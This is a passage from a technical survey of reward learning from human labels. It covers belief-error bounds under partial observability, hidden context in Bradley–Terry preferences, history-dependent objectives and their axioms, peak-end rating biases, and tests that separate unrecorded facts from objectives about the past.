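For any two states, the sum measures how much their possible next states have in common, and $\kappa_P$ is the smallest such overlap in the world (and across all the models the learner might settle on). A value of 1 means that the next state doesn't depend on the current one. A value of 0 means that some pair of states has no possible next state in common. The quantity $\kappa_\Phi$ is the same overlap for observations, and a value of 1 means that they reveal nothing about the state. The stability condition is

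$$\alpha=(1-\kappa_P)(4-3\kappa_\Phi)<1$$

At each step, the old error shrinks by at least the factor $\alpha$ on average and the faulty model adds a new error of at most $c$. Summing the series gives a limit on the expected distance between the learner's belief and the correct one:

$$\mathbb E\,\lVert b_t-b_t^{*}\rVert\le\frac{1-\alpha^t}{1-\alpha}\,c$$

With $\kappa_P=0.8$ and $\kappa_\Phi=0.5$, $\alpha=0.2\times2.5=0.5$, so the belief error is never more than twice the one-step error. Zolnouri and Cayci give a four-state example with $\alpha=0.88$, where the bound is about 8 times the one-step error. Each state in it has at least a 7% probability of moving to any other state in a single step.

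Few physical tasks meet this condition. An agent that holds a key still holds it at the next step, and an agent without one still has none, so the two have no next state in common and $\kappa_P=0$. Then $\alpha=4-3\kappa_\Phi$, which is at least 1 whatever the observations are, and the guarantee doesn't apply. Even the four-cell corridor of Kaelbling and colleagues fails the condition, because agents at opposite ends cannot reach the same cell in one move.

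This limitation matters for the view as a whole because the guarantee leaves out facts that persist, like keys and clean hands, and those are the facts that make the distant past informative. With $\kappa_P=0.8$, if no new evidence arrives, at most 20% of the difference between two beliefs remains after one step and less than 1% after three, so a reward model would have little use for a long memory.

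Beliefs can still be accurate when the guarantee doesn't apply, as they are in the original key task for anyone who knows the rules. But small errors in the model can add up. Suppose the learned model includes a 1% chance per step of losing the key, although nobody ever loses it. An agent picks up the key and walks around for 50 steps. Its positions provide no further evidence about the key, so the learner's belief that the agent has it falls from 1 to 0.61.

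A camera that occasionally showed a glint would correct much of this error. Some theorems assume such evidence rather than change in the hidden state. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022) proves that beliefs forget a wrong starting point exponentially fast if different beliefs always lead to measurably different observations. *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022) builds a learning method on this result. The camera meets this requirement, unlike a record of positions alone. But these theorems concern a wrong starting belief, while Zolnouri and Cayci deal with a model that adds a new error at every step. They acknowledge that their own condition may be too strict for nearly deterministic worlds.

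### Three sources of error in the reward

The main theorem of Zolnouri and Cayci limits the error in the reward weights. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

$$\lVert\hat\mu-\mu^{*}\rVert\;\lesssim\;\underbrace{\frac{\sqrt d}{\rho\sqrt N}}_{\text{label noise}}+\underbrace{\frac{T B\,\varepsilon}{\sqrt\zeta}}_{\text{model mismatch}}+\underbrace{r_\mu\sqrt\zeta}_{\text{regularization}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of comparisons, $d$ the number of features, $T$ the length of a trajectory and $\varepsilon$ the average belief error. $B$ and $r_\mu$ limit the size of the features and the weights. The norm on the left gives more weight to directions in which the data varies, and the small constant $\zeta$ keeps it well defined when the data doesn't vary in some direction.

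Labeling more comparisons reduces only the label noise. Zolnouri and Cayci set $\zeta$ roughly in proportion to $\varepsilon$, which makes the other two terms proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$. To halve those terms, the learner has to cut its belief error to a quarter, which requires a better model of the world. A designer who sees the reward model stop improving might therefore do better to collect more unlabeled trajectories or install a sensor than to pay for more labels.

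The limit itself is loose for long episodes. The factor $\rho$ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the range of possible return differences:

$$\rho=\frac{1}{2+e^{2TBr_\mu}+e^{-2TBr_\mu}}$$

In the paper's own test, with $T=10$, $B=0.1$ and $r_\mu=1$, this quantity is about 0.1. With 100 steps instead of 10, it would be about two billionths, and the label-noise term would be too large to rule anything out.

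Zolnouri and Cayci tested each stage separately on synthetic data. For the reward stage, they added errors of a chosen size to the features instead of running a belief filter, and used up to 50,000 simulated comparisons. More comparisons reduced the error in the weights, and larger belief errors generally increased it, as the theorem predicts. For the model-learning stage, they kept only worlds that passed a screening, all with $\alpha$ very close to 0.5, so the tests include no hidden facts that persist. They also used no human labels and did not test against a reward model that uses only observations. The results support the theorem's account of how errors spread, but they don't show how much a designer gains from using beliefs in practice.

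### When the labeler can see the hidden state

The theorem also depends on Zolnouri and Cayci's assumption that the difference in expected returns under the correct belief determines the probability of each choice the labeler makes. This fits a labeler who has only the learner's observations and reasons perfectly from them, but not one who can see the key. Even labelers who lack the hidden state may reason less well than the theorem requires.

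Suppose the agent can go to the chest or pick up a coin worth 2. The chest is worth 12 to an agent with the key and nothing to an agent without it, and given the record, there is a 30% chance that the agent has the key. The difference in return, chest minus coin, is +10 with probability 0.3 and −2 with probability 0.7. Its mean is +1.6, so the chest is the better choice on average.

A labeler who sees the key compares the actual returns. When the agent has the key, the labeler picks the chest almost every time, and otherwise only 12% of the time:

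$$0.3\,\sigma(10)+0.7\,\sigma(-2)\approx 0.300+0.083=0.383$$

The symbol $\sigma$ is the logistic function of the Bradley–Terry model. The chest wins only 38% of comparisons, although a difference of +1.6 should give it 83%. A learner that fits the 38% directly assigns the chest a reward about 0.5 lower than the coin's, and an agent trained on that reward takes the coin every time.

The distortion arises because the logistic function $\sigma$ flattens out. A lead of 10 wins almost every comparison, but so would a lead of 5, so the labels don't show how large the lead was. If $\Delta$ is the difference in return, the average of $\sigma(\Delta)$ over the hidden states differs from $\sigma$ of the average $\Delta$. The two are nearly equal when the differences are small. If the returns in the example were ten times smaller, the learner would estimate the mean difference as 0.14, close to the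 true value of 0.16. Numerical scores avoid the problem because a least-squares fit to them recovers the average return of each option.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, define hidden context as anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model. This includes facts that the labeler can observe and the system cannot, differences between labelers, errors of judgment, and data that combines labels for different goals. In their opening example, a chatbot for college applicants learns from customers who mostly have high incomes. Most would rather not read about grants for low-income students, so the chatbot stops mentioning them, even though the information matters far more to the few who need it than it bothers the rest.

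They prove that a Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory that here means the average probability that an option wins against the others. This ranking matches the ranking by expected return in some cases, for example if the hidden context adds independent noise from the same well-behaved distribution to every option. A key violates this condition because it changes the value of the chest but not of the coin.

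They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by expected return from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They assume a labeler who always picks the better option for the actual hidden state. If the chest is worth 12 with the key, its average value is 3.6, which is more than the coin is worth. If the chest is worth 3 with the key, its average value is 0.9, which is less than the coin is worth. In both cases the labeler picks the chest exactly when the agent has the key, so the labels are identical even though the rankings differ.

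To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues train models that predict a distribution of values for each option instead of a single number. They then calculate what share of the variation the visible features explain. In conversations where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, the share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. The test did detect missing information, but that information was the raters' instructions, which are part of the objective and not a fact about the world. A low share alone is therefore no evidence that the record lacks part of the environment.

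### What later work adds

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, extend the impossibility result to any labeler whose choice probabilities vary continuously with the difference in value, including a Bradley–Terry labeler. They also show that the learned ranking can depend on which options the designer includes. In one example with three responses, raising the third response's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. They calculated that changing how often each answer appears could alter the ranking for 306 of 1,519 opinion survey questions.

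*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that a Bradley–Terry fit finds the closest match to the observed choice probabilities, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. With only the chest and the coin, the match is perfect, and the model correctly predicts that the chest will win 38% of the time. The learned reward still ranks the two in the wrong order, and no test of how well it predicts choices would reveal the mistake.

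Shirali and colleagues propose a correction based on the variance of $\Delta$, whose mean is $\bar\Delta$:

$$\mathbb E[\sigma(\Delta)]\approx\sigma(\bar\Delta)+\tfrac12\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta)$$

This correction helps when the hidden context makes a moderate difference, but it fails where the distortion is largest. For the chest, the right-hand side is $0.83-1.40=-0.57$, which cannot be a probability. Estimating the variance also requires pairs of labels known to come from the same person. Similarly, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) show in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that one anonymous choice per labeler is not enough to separate lasting differences between people from random noise, but repeated labels from the same person are.

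Both remedies treat the labeler's type as the hidden context. If the hidden context is a fact about the episode, the researcher should instead collect a second label for the same episodes. In the chest example, two labels for the same pair of episodes would disagree 15% of the time, since both labelers see the same key, while labels for different episodes with identical records would disagree 47% of the time. A gap that large would show that the labelers are responding to something in the episodes that the system didn't store.

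The impossibility results apply when comparisons are the only source of information about the hidden context. A learner with a good model of the world has another source, because the belief varies from one history to the next. It can calculate the chance of each choice for every possible hidden state and then average those chances:

$$P(\text{chest}\succ\text{coin}\mid h)=\sum_s b(s)\,\sigma(\Delta(s))$$

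Suppose the chance of a key, given the camera reports, is 0.3 in some episodes and 0.8 in others. The chest then wins 38% and 82% of comparisons, and only the differences +10 and −2 fit both figures. In practice, the learner would need many labels to distinguish +10 from +8, but it would soon find that the chest is worth far more than the coin to an agent with the key. The formula is correct only if the labeler saw whether the agent had the key. If the labeler saw only the camera reports and reasoned correctly from them, the learner should average the returns first, as Zolnouri and Cayci do.

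## The view that the objective concerns the sequence of events

On this view, how an outcome came about is part of what the labeler values, so a reward model would need the past even if the record contained the full current state. People often seem to care about this history. They want a robot to bring coffee in response to a request, and a builder to get approval before knocking down a wall.

### Rewards for behavior over time

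Bacchus and colleagues came to this view through work on planning. They point out that it is usually easy to describe a robot's world so that the current state predicts the effects of each action. It is often harder to describe the designer's goals in terms of the same states, because those goals include responding to requests, meeting deadlines or keeping something safe throughout.

Even a simple goal leaves open how the past should count. Suppose a hospital robot should take medicine to a bedside. A reward for every step at the bedside encourages the robot to stay there. Bacchus and colleagues also write formulas that reward only the first arrival, every step after the first arrival, or at most one arrival in any $k$ steps. The robot would behave differently under each formula, although the hospital is the same. For deadlines, they add together rewards for arriving within one, two and three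 steps of the request. If each is worth 1, the robot earns 3 for arriving after one step, 2 after two steps and 1 after three, even if the patient and the medicine are in the same condition in all three cases.

Thiébaux and colleagues define a decision process with non-Markovian rewards in which the agent observes the full state, so the past cannot be evidence about a hidden fact. The definition makes the view precise, but the case that real labelers have objectives of this kind depends on whether the examples are sound.

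### Clean hands, coffee and permission

One way to test an example is to keep the full state fixed and change only the history. If the labeler still judges what follows the same way, the history was only evidence about the current state.

Gaon and Brafman's hand-washing example does badly on this test. A labeler who valued the washing for its own sake would have no reason to require that the hands stay clean afterward. Together, the two conditions roughly pick out the episodes in which the hands are clean now, but they get some cases wrong. A cook who has just put on sterile gloves instead of washing fails the rule, and a cook who washed in dirty water passes it. If the labeler would rather eat the first cook's food, the labeler cares about clean hands, and a good enough sensor could replace the history.

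The coffee example is less clear because the labeler may care that somebody wants coffee now, or that somebody asked for it. These differ if one visitor wants coffee but hasn't asked, and another asked but has since changed their mind without telling anyone. Only the first visitor should get coffee if the labeler cares about what people want, and only the second should if the labeler cares about responding to requests.

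The formulas don't show which reading is right. Bacchus and colleagues give no reward for a delivery that nobody requested, which fits the second reading. But they also note that requests can be fulfilled or forgotten and may expire, and one of their formulas rewards only the first delivery after a request. That formula depends on whether a request is outstanding, which in many offices is a present fact, such as an open ticket on a screen.

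Permission is a better case for the view. Suppose two patients under anesthetic need the same operation. One agreed to it beforehand. Nobody asked the other, who would have said yes. Both operations go equally well, and neither patient will remember whether anyone asked. Many people would still say that the surgeon who didn't ask did something wrong. The basic formula for responding to a command expresses this objective if consent replaces the command: the surgeon operates now, and the patient consented at some point in the past.

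It is hard to find a present physical fact that explains the difference in value between the two cases. Both patients were willing, so willingness can't be the difference. Nor can a signed form, since consent remains valid if the form burns, and a forged form doesn't create consent. It is true now that the first patient "has consented", but this only restates a past event in the present tense. That event also has no effect on how the operation goes.

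Some rules about permission work differently. Someone who tells a robot to knock before entering may only want not to be disturbed. In that case, the objective depends on whether the person minds the robot coming in now, and the answer to the knock is evidence about that.

### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

These examples rely on intuitions about what people value. There are also proofs that no Markov reward can express some tasks, though only some of those proofs concern the past.

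*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) defines one kind of task as a set of acceptable policies, where a policy assigns one action to each state. A reward expresses the task if every acceptable policy has a higher expected return than every unacceptable one. The main example has two states, left and right, and two actions, and the agent should choose a different action in each state. The acceptable policies are therefore action 1 on the left with action 2 on the right, and the reverse.

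To see why no Markov reward works, let both actions move the agent to the other state, and let it start on the left. Let $x_i$ be the reward for action $i$ on the left, $y_j$ the reward for action $j$ on the right, and $\gamma$ the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards. The return of the policy that takes action $i$ on the left and $j$ on the right is

$$V_{ij}=\frac{x_i+\gamma y_j}{1-\gamma^2}$$

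Adding the returns of the two acceptable policies gives the same total as adding those of the other two:

$$V_{12}+V_{21}=V_{11}+V_{22}$$

Each side contains all four rewards exactly once. If both acceptable policies had higher returns than both of the others, the left side would be larger, so no choice of rewards can express the task.

This result concerns history, because the problem is solved if the state also includes the agent's last action. The designer can then give a reward of 1 whenever the new action differs from the last one. The acceptable policies earn 1 at every step after the first, and the other two earn nothing. Abel and colleagues give a similar task in a grid, where the agent may move in any direction but must always move in the same one. The designer could reward that agent for repeating its last move.

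In another of their examples, the designer wants the agent to choose action 2 in the starting state and action 1 in the other state, but an agent that chooses action 2 at the start never reaches the other state. A policy that would choose action 2 in both states therefore behaves identically. Even a reward that used the complete history couldn't distinguish the two policies, because they produce the same histories.

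Abel and colleagues also sampled random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were impossible to express. So the problem isn't limited to specially built examples, though the sets were chosen at random and not drawn from what people want.

Skalse and Abate (2024) study three classes of task in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. They mostly use a stricter standard, under which the reward must rank all policies correctly.

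If a task combines several rewards, a single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only when the ranking follows a weighted sum of those rewards. For example, it cannot express the aim of maximizing the lowest of several expected returns, except in trivial cases. Part of Skalse and Abate's explanation is that an agent that can collect either of two rewards should consider which one it has less of, and that depends on its history.

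Memory doesn't solve the whole problem, however. Suppose one route gives 10 units of the first reward and none of the second, and another route gives the reverse. The lower of the two expected returns is 0 on either route, but it is 5 for an agent that tosses a coin to choose between them, because that agent expects 5 of each reward. Under any reward for trajectories, even one that depends on the whole history, the coin toss's expected value is the average of the two routes' values, so it can't be higher than both. Adding memory doesn't help because the options are still ranked by expected value.

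Skalse and Abate prove that, if the discount factor is at least 0.5, two Markov rewards that rank all trajectories in the same order have returns that differ only by rescaling and shifting. A designer therefore can't make an agent risk-averse by finding a Markov reward whose return is, for example, the square root of the original return.

This limit does come from history. Suppose a person values a total at its square root and must choose between a sure 5 and a 50% chance of 11. Starting from 0, the sure 5 is worth 2.24 and the gamble is worth 1.66 on average, so the person takes the 5. Starting from 100, the sure 5 brings the value to 10.247 and the gamble brings it to 10.268 on average, so the person gambles. The choice depends on the total so far, and adding that total to the state makes the reward Markov. If the rewards are dollars in an account, the total is the current balance, which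 is a fact about the present.

Some instructions concern what the agent could do, such as always being able to return to the starting state. Skalse and Abate call these modal tasks. For any one environment, some Markov reward ranks the policies correctly, but no single reward does so in every environment unless the task doesn't really depend on the environment. Whether the agent can return depends on where it is now and how the world works, not on how it got there. The designer therefore needs to know the environment's transitions to write the reward, and information about the agent's past can't replace that knowledge.

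### An axiom about choices

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) describe reward as a notation. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they express the same preferences. By that reasoning, whether an objective depends on history should be a question about preferences, not about how someone wrote the reward down.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, find the exact condition. They start with preferences between lotteries whose outcomes are histories. If these preferences satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, every history $h$ can be given a utility $u(h)$ so that the preferred lottery always has the higher expected utility. The axioms require that the preferences compare every pair of lotteries and contain no cycles, that mixing two lotteries with a third in the same proportion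 doesn't change their order, and that small changes in probability don't cause jumps in value.

These four axioms are enough for some reward to exist. It is the change in utility when the next step $t$ is added to the history:

$$r(t;h)=u(h\cdot t)-u(h)$$

This reward may depend on everything in $h$. To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal $\gamma$-indifference. Write $t\cdot A$ for the step $t$ followed by the continuation $A$, and $\sim$ for "is exactly as good as". For every step $t$ there must be a number $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 such that, for all continuations $A$ and $B$,

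$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot A)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B\;\sim\;\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot B)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A$$

The case $\gamma(t)=1$ is the easiest to understand. A coin toss between "$t$, then $A$" and "$B$" must be exactly as good as a coin toss between "$t$, then $B$" and "$A$". Both tosses offer the same step and the same continuations with the same probabilities, and they differ only in which continuation follows $t$. In terms of utility, the axiom becomes

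$$u(t\cdot A)-u(t\cdot B)=\gamma(t)\,[u(A)-u(B)]$$

An earlier step can weaken or remove a preference between two continuations, but it can't reverse that preference or create a new one. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when $u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)u(h)$, which makes utility a discounted sum of Markov rewards.

In the basic version, a step consists of the agent's own observation and action. Bowling and colleagues also give a version for a designer who sees more than the agent. If the designer sees the environment's states and the agent's actions, the axiom applies to sequences of those, and the theorem gives a reward $r(s,a)$. If this designer sees the full state and satisfies the first four axioms but violates the fifth, the objective must depend on history, because a missing fact about the world can't explain the violation.

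The key task shows how this works. Let every agent hold a key from the beginning, and let $t$ be a step in the key zone. $A$ is ten steps in the treasure zone, and $B$ is ten steps in an empty corner. Now offer the labeler two coin tosses:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Toss 1 | Key zone, then treasure | Corner |
| Toss 2 | Key zone, then corner | Treasure, with no visit to the key zone |

A labeler who cares about holding the key values both tosses at 5. A labeler who cares about fetching it values the first toss at 5 and the second at 0. Changing $\gamma(t)$ doesn't alter that 0, because it changes only the probabilities, and every outcome of the second toss is worth 0 to the second labeler. The claim that an objective is "genuinely" history-dependent therefore becomes a claim about which lotteries a fully informed labeler would choose.

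The axiom applies to all sequences, including ones the environment never produces. Nobody faces this choice in the original key task, so a labeler could violate the axiom without this being visible in the labels. A researcher testing for a violation would have to create episodes with matching present states but different histories.

The theorem also assumes coherent preferences, but psychologists have shown that people's choices violate the standard axioms in many ways. Bowling and colleagues respond that having a goal is different from how people behave in pursuing it. That is a fair answer to a question about what goals are, but it is less helpful to someone who has to learn the goal from people's labels.

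### Writing the past into the state

One objection is that any history can be made part of the state by adding a record of it. Gaon and Brafman write that this is always possible "except for pathological cases", and Bowling and colleagues allow the designer's states to include a finite-state machine that tracks events. If every objective can be made Markov this way, the distinction might seem to be only about how the state is defined.

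For a reward due only once, Thiébaux and colleagues record the relevant history in one extra bit. In their example, the equivalent MDP has four states instead of two, because each original state has one copy for before the reward and another for the moment of the reward or any time after it. An optimal policy for the larger MDP is also optimal for the original problem.

So the objection is right about planning. But the definition of equivalence requires that the copies of a state have the same actions, with the same probabilities of leading to each original state. The new information therefore only records the past, and adding it changes neither the world nor the preferences.

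A better question is how much memory the preferences require beyond the physical state. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, answers it for a decision maker whose tastes and attitude to risk can depend on past consumption. Haskell treats two histories as equivalent if

1. they end in the same physical state,
2. the decision maker values every common plan for the future equally after either of them,
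3. they remain equivalent after any common next step.

Each group of equivalent histories becomes one state. Under Haskell's assumptions, this gives the smallest extension of the physical state that lets the decision maker evaluate plans step by step. The size of the extension depends on the preferences, not on how someone writes them.

Applying the method to future rewards in the key task gives different results for the two labelers. If the labeler cares about holding the key, the agent's position and whether it has the key are enough, so the extension adds nothing. If the labeler cares about fetching the key, each physical state splits in two according to whether the agent has visited the key zone. The designer can add that bit to the state for either labeler, but only the second labeler's preferences require it.

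Haskell also separates the memory into beliefs and tastes, under further conditions. For example, a farmer who has lived through several droughts may expect another (a belief), and a farmer used to a high income may get less satisfaction from an average year (a taste). This resembles the distinction between the past as evidence and the past as part of the objective, except that Haskell groups attitudes to risk with beliefs. The separation fails in some models because one memory affects both beliefs and tastes.

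The method still needs someone to specify the physical state. A critic could reply that a complete physical description always contains some trace of the past, such as a memory in somebody's brain, so no two histories lead to exactly the same state. But a labeler who cares about consent treats these traces as evidence of what happened. The labeler would change their judgment on learning that a trace was false, which would make no sense if the trace itself were what mattered.

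### Rating habits

Labels can depend on the order of events even when the labeler doesn't value that order. The best-known example is the peak-end rule, which holds that people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end. *From Experience to Memory* traces the rule to a 1993 study in which people moved a slider to show how they felt while watching short film clips. A weighted average of the most extreme and last slider ratings best predicted how they later rated the whole clip.

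*Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* describes a related experiment. In one trial, people held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another, they did the same, then kept the hand in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which most still found painful. Given a choice of which trial to repeat, most picked the longer one.

Suppose, for illustration, that the pain is 8 per second for the first 60 seconds and falls evenly from 8 to 6 over the long trial's extra 30 seconds. The total is 480 for the short trial and 690 for the long one. If the rating is the average of the peak and the end, the short trial gets 8 and the long one 7, so the long trial is rated less bad even though it contains all the pain of the short one and more. An agent trained on such ratings would learn to add a mildly unpleasant ending to a very unpleasant experience.

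The axiom of Bowling and colleagues doesn't distinguish this habit from a real concern with history. If one experience has pain of 5 and then 1, and another has pain of 2 and then 2, their peak-end ratings are 3 and 2, so the second seems better. If both follow a moment of pain at 8, the ratings become 4.5 and 5, and the first seems better. The earlier moment has reversed the preference between the two continuations, which the axiom forbids. This violation shows that the ratings depend on history, but not whether the person would defend them.

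Whether an agent should satisfy the habit depends partly on whose experience the rating describes. A labeler scores a video of a robot to measure how well the robot behaved. The labeler's memory of the video has no value of its own, so any distortion it causes is a measurement error, and the agent should follow the underlying value. But a patient who rates a medical procedure has to live with the memory, and a better memory may be worth some extra discomfort. Research on the rule often describes this as a conflict between an experiencing self and a remembering self, as in *The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks*. In such cases it is reasonable to tell the person that the longer procedure hurts more in total but that people remember it as less bad, and to ask which they want. Someone who cares about consent would probably still care about it after hearing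 all the facts, while many people in the cold-water experiment might change their preference.

Some evidence suggests that the extra weight people give to peaks is a by-product of how they learn. *Trace-Mediated Peak Bias* (2026) finds a similar bias in deep reinforcement learning systems that use simple updates, and suggests that the human bias may come from an equally simple learning rule. If so, it is less likely that people give peaks extra weight because they value them. They still might, since people can come to endorse a preference whatever its origin.

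It is also unclear how strongly the rule affects reward labels. *Mental effort and discomfort* found that the average, the peak and the end each helped predict how people remembered a demanding task, while the total did not. However, *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites evidence that the effect weakens after some weeks and is weaker for everyday episodes. When people rated whole days, their average feeling over time best predicted their ratings, and they largely ignored the ends. Labelers usually give scores right after watching, when the effect should be strongest, but watching a robot is a much milder experience than a painful procedure. All these studies also concern people's own feelings, not their scores for an agent.

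Researchers who learn rewards from people have treated the rule both as an error to reduce and as a pattern to use. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) warns that the rule may lead labelers to weight some steps more than others. The experimenters therefore looped each video with no time limit so labelers could review every part. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) builds the rule into a model of when people step in to correct a robot. One version assumes that the perceived value of the robot's behavior rises to a peak and then falls until the person intervenes, and estimates where the peak was.

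Correcting for a habit requires knowing what the habit is. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) simulated people who were short-sighted and gave too much weight to extreme moments. Estimating how consistently such a person chooses the better option led to better rewards learned from comparisons than assuming a fixed level of consistency. But a single number for consistency can't represent which moments a person overweights. The simulation also included a method with a perfect model of the biased person, but nobody has such a model for real labelers.

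Ratings alone don't show whether labelers care about the sequence of events. In a user study in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), people often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar returns under the environment's own reward. The researchers take this as a sign of preferences that the environment's reward leaves out, but rating habits could produce the same pattern. Looping the videos, so that labelers can rewatch the beginning, offers a partial check. If their scores change, at least part of the original weighting came from memory. If they still care about the order of events, forgetting can't be the reason.

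## Can data tell the two apart?

Labels alone can't show whether a hidden fact or a history-dependent objective explains them if the recorded history determines the hidden fact. If the history leaves that fact uncertain, the labels contain some evidence, and a designer who can set up unusual episodes can get much more evidence. Researchers have also built tests for hidden state or memory that use other data, such as how observations change over time or how an expert acts.

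### When the record determines the hidden fact

Let $\xi_{\le t}$ be the recorded history up to step $t$, and let $k_t$ be the hidden fact. Assume that a fixed rule $\kappa$ computes the fact from the history, so that $k_t=\kappa(\xi_{\le t})$. In the key task of Early and colleagues, $\kappa$ checks whether any position so far lies in the key zone. One labeler cares about the present fact, and another cares about the past events from which $\kappa$ computes it. Their returns are equal for every possible record:

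$$G_{\text{now}}(\xi)=\sum_t R(s_t,a_t,k_t)=\sum_t R\big(s_t,a_t,\kappa(\xi_{\le t})\big)=G_{\text{past}}(\xi)$$

Suppose both labelers turn returns into labels in the same way, whether by giving scores with some random error or by making Bradley–Terry choices. Every label $y$ then has the same probability under both explanations, and so does every dataset of $N$ labels:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{N}\frac{P_{\text{now}}(y_i\mid\xi_i)}{P_{\text{past}}(y_i\mid\xi_i)}=1$$

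By Bayes' rule, the labels do not change the odds between the two explanations. A larger network or more labels would not change them either. This is a short derivation from the definitions and not a published theorem, but Murjani and Patel's result on models with equal likelihoods leads to the same conclusion.

Labels can still rule out particular explanations. If labelers reward only the first arrival at the treasure, holding a key doesn't explain their scores, but another present fact might, such as whether the chest still contains treasure. A present fact can match a rule about the past only if the two change together. Someone who knows the environment may be sure that no such fact exists, but that knowledge doesn't come from the labels.

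### Labelers who agree about something unrecorded

The proof no longer applies if two episodes with the same record can differ in the hidden fact. Say half the agents begin with a key, which the labelers can see but the system doesn't store. Among episodes in which the agent takes the same path to the treasure and stays for ten steps, labelers who care about the key give about 10 to agents that have one and about 0 to the others. No function of the record can predict which score an episode will get, yet two labelers who watch the same episode will mostly agree.

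The covariance of their scores measures this agreement. If the labelers use the same standard and make independent errors, then for a fixed record $\xi$

$$\mathrm{Cov}(y_1,y_2\mid\xi)=\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb E[y\mid\xi,k]\,\big|\,\xi\big)$$

The right-hand side is the variance that the hidden fact causes. Here it is 25, because the expected score is 0 or 10 with equal probability. If each labeler's error has a variance of 4, the correlation between the two scores is 25/29, or about 0.86. For labelers who care only about the recorded history, the expected score is the same in all these episodes, so the covariance is 0. This also follows from the definitions. The chest example showed the same effect in comparisons.

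The closest published test comes from Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*. They wanted to know whether experts use information that an algorithm doesn't have. Their data contains recorded features $X$, an outcome $Y$ and the expert's prediction $\hat Y$. If the expert has no useful information beyond $X$, then $Y$ and $\hat Y$ are independent given $X$. The test has three steps:

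1. Pair up cases with the same or nearly the same features.
2. Swap the two predictions in each pair with probability 1/2, and repeat this to create many shuffled datasets.
3. Count how often the shuffled predictions are at least as accurate as the real ones.

If the shuffled predictions are almost never as accurate as the originals, the expert probably used information outside the record. The same procedure would test whether two labelers respond to the same unrecorded information if a second labeler's score replaced the outcome.

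Alur and colleagues applied their test to emergency physicians' decisions about whether to admit patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. They found strong evidence that the physicians used information missing from a standard nine-input risk score, although the score was arguably more accurate than the physicians. A reward model could likewise predict labels well and still lack a fact that the labelers use.

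Exact matches are rare when the record is a long list of coordinates, and near matches can mislead. For a test at level $\alpha$, Alur and colleagues prove that the false-alarm rate is at most

$$\alpha+\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^L\big)+\frac{1}{K+1}$$

Here $L$ is the number of pairs and $K$ is the number of shuffled datasets. The quantity $\varepsilon$ measures how far the worst pair is from a fair swap, and ranges from 0 for an exact match to 1/2. With 100 pairs, an $\varepsilon$ of only 0.001 adds 9.5 percentage points to the limit.

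In the key task, one path may clip the corner of the key zone while an almost identical path just misses it. Both labelers would give the first path 10 and the second 0. Under the test, their agreement would indicate missing information, even though the record contains everything they used. A designer with a simulator can avoid this by replaying exactly the same recorded path with and without the key.

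Even genuine agreement among labelers doesn't show that the missing information concerns the present. If a system stores a robot's positions but no sound, labelers who want the robot to knock before it enters will agree about whether it knocked. Their objective depends on a past event that the record lacks. A lack of agreement doesn't settle the question either, because the record may determine the hidden fact or the labelers may not have noticed it.

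### Four cases of the key task

A more direct approach is to create episodes for which the two explanations predict different rewards. An agent at the treasure either has or hasn't visited the key zone, and it either holds a key or doesn't. This gives four cases, and the table shows the reward for one step in the treasure zone under three objectives.

| Visited the key zone | Holds the key | Reward for holding the key | Reward for the visit | Reward requiring both |
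|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary data from the key task contains only the first two cases, where all three objectives agree. The other two cases separate them.

Real labelers may give partial credit. Let $v$ be 1 if the agent has visited the key zone, let $k$ be 1 if it holds the key, and write the reward as

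$$r=a\,v+b\,k+c\,v\,k$$

In ordinary data, $v$ and $k$ are always equal, so the designer can learn only the sum $a+b+c$ from the labels. An agent that has visited but has no key earns $a$, and an agent that has a key but hasn't visited earns $b$. Given $a$ and $b$, the designer can subtract them from the sum to find $c$.

In a simulator, the designer can create the missing cases by setting the key variable directly. One agent starts with a key and takes a path that avoids the key zone. Another walks through the key zone, and the designer deletes its key before it reaches the treasure. Labelers should be able to see that the agent didn't cause these changes, because they might otherwise mark it down for stealing or losing a key. The designer can isolate the effect of holding the key by replaying a single path with and without it, and the effect of visiting the key zone by comparing two agents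 that both hold keys, one that went through the zone and one that took an equally long path beside it.

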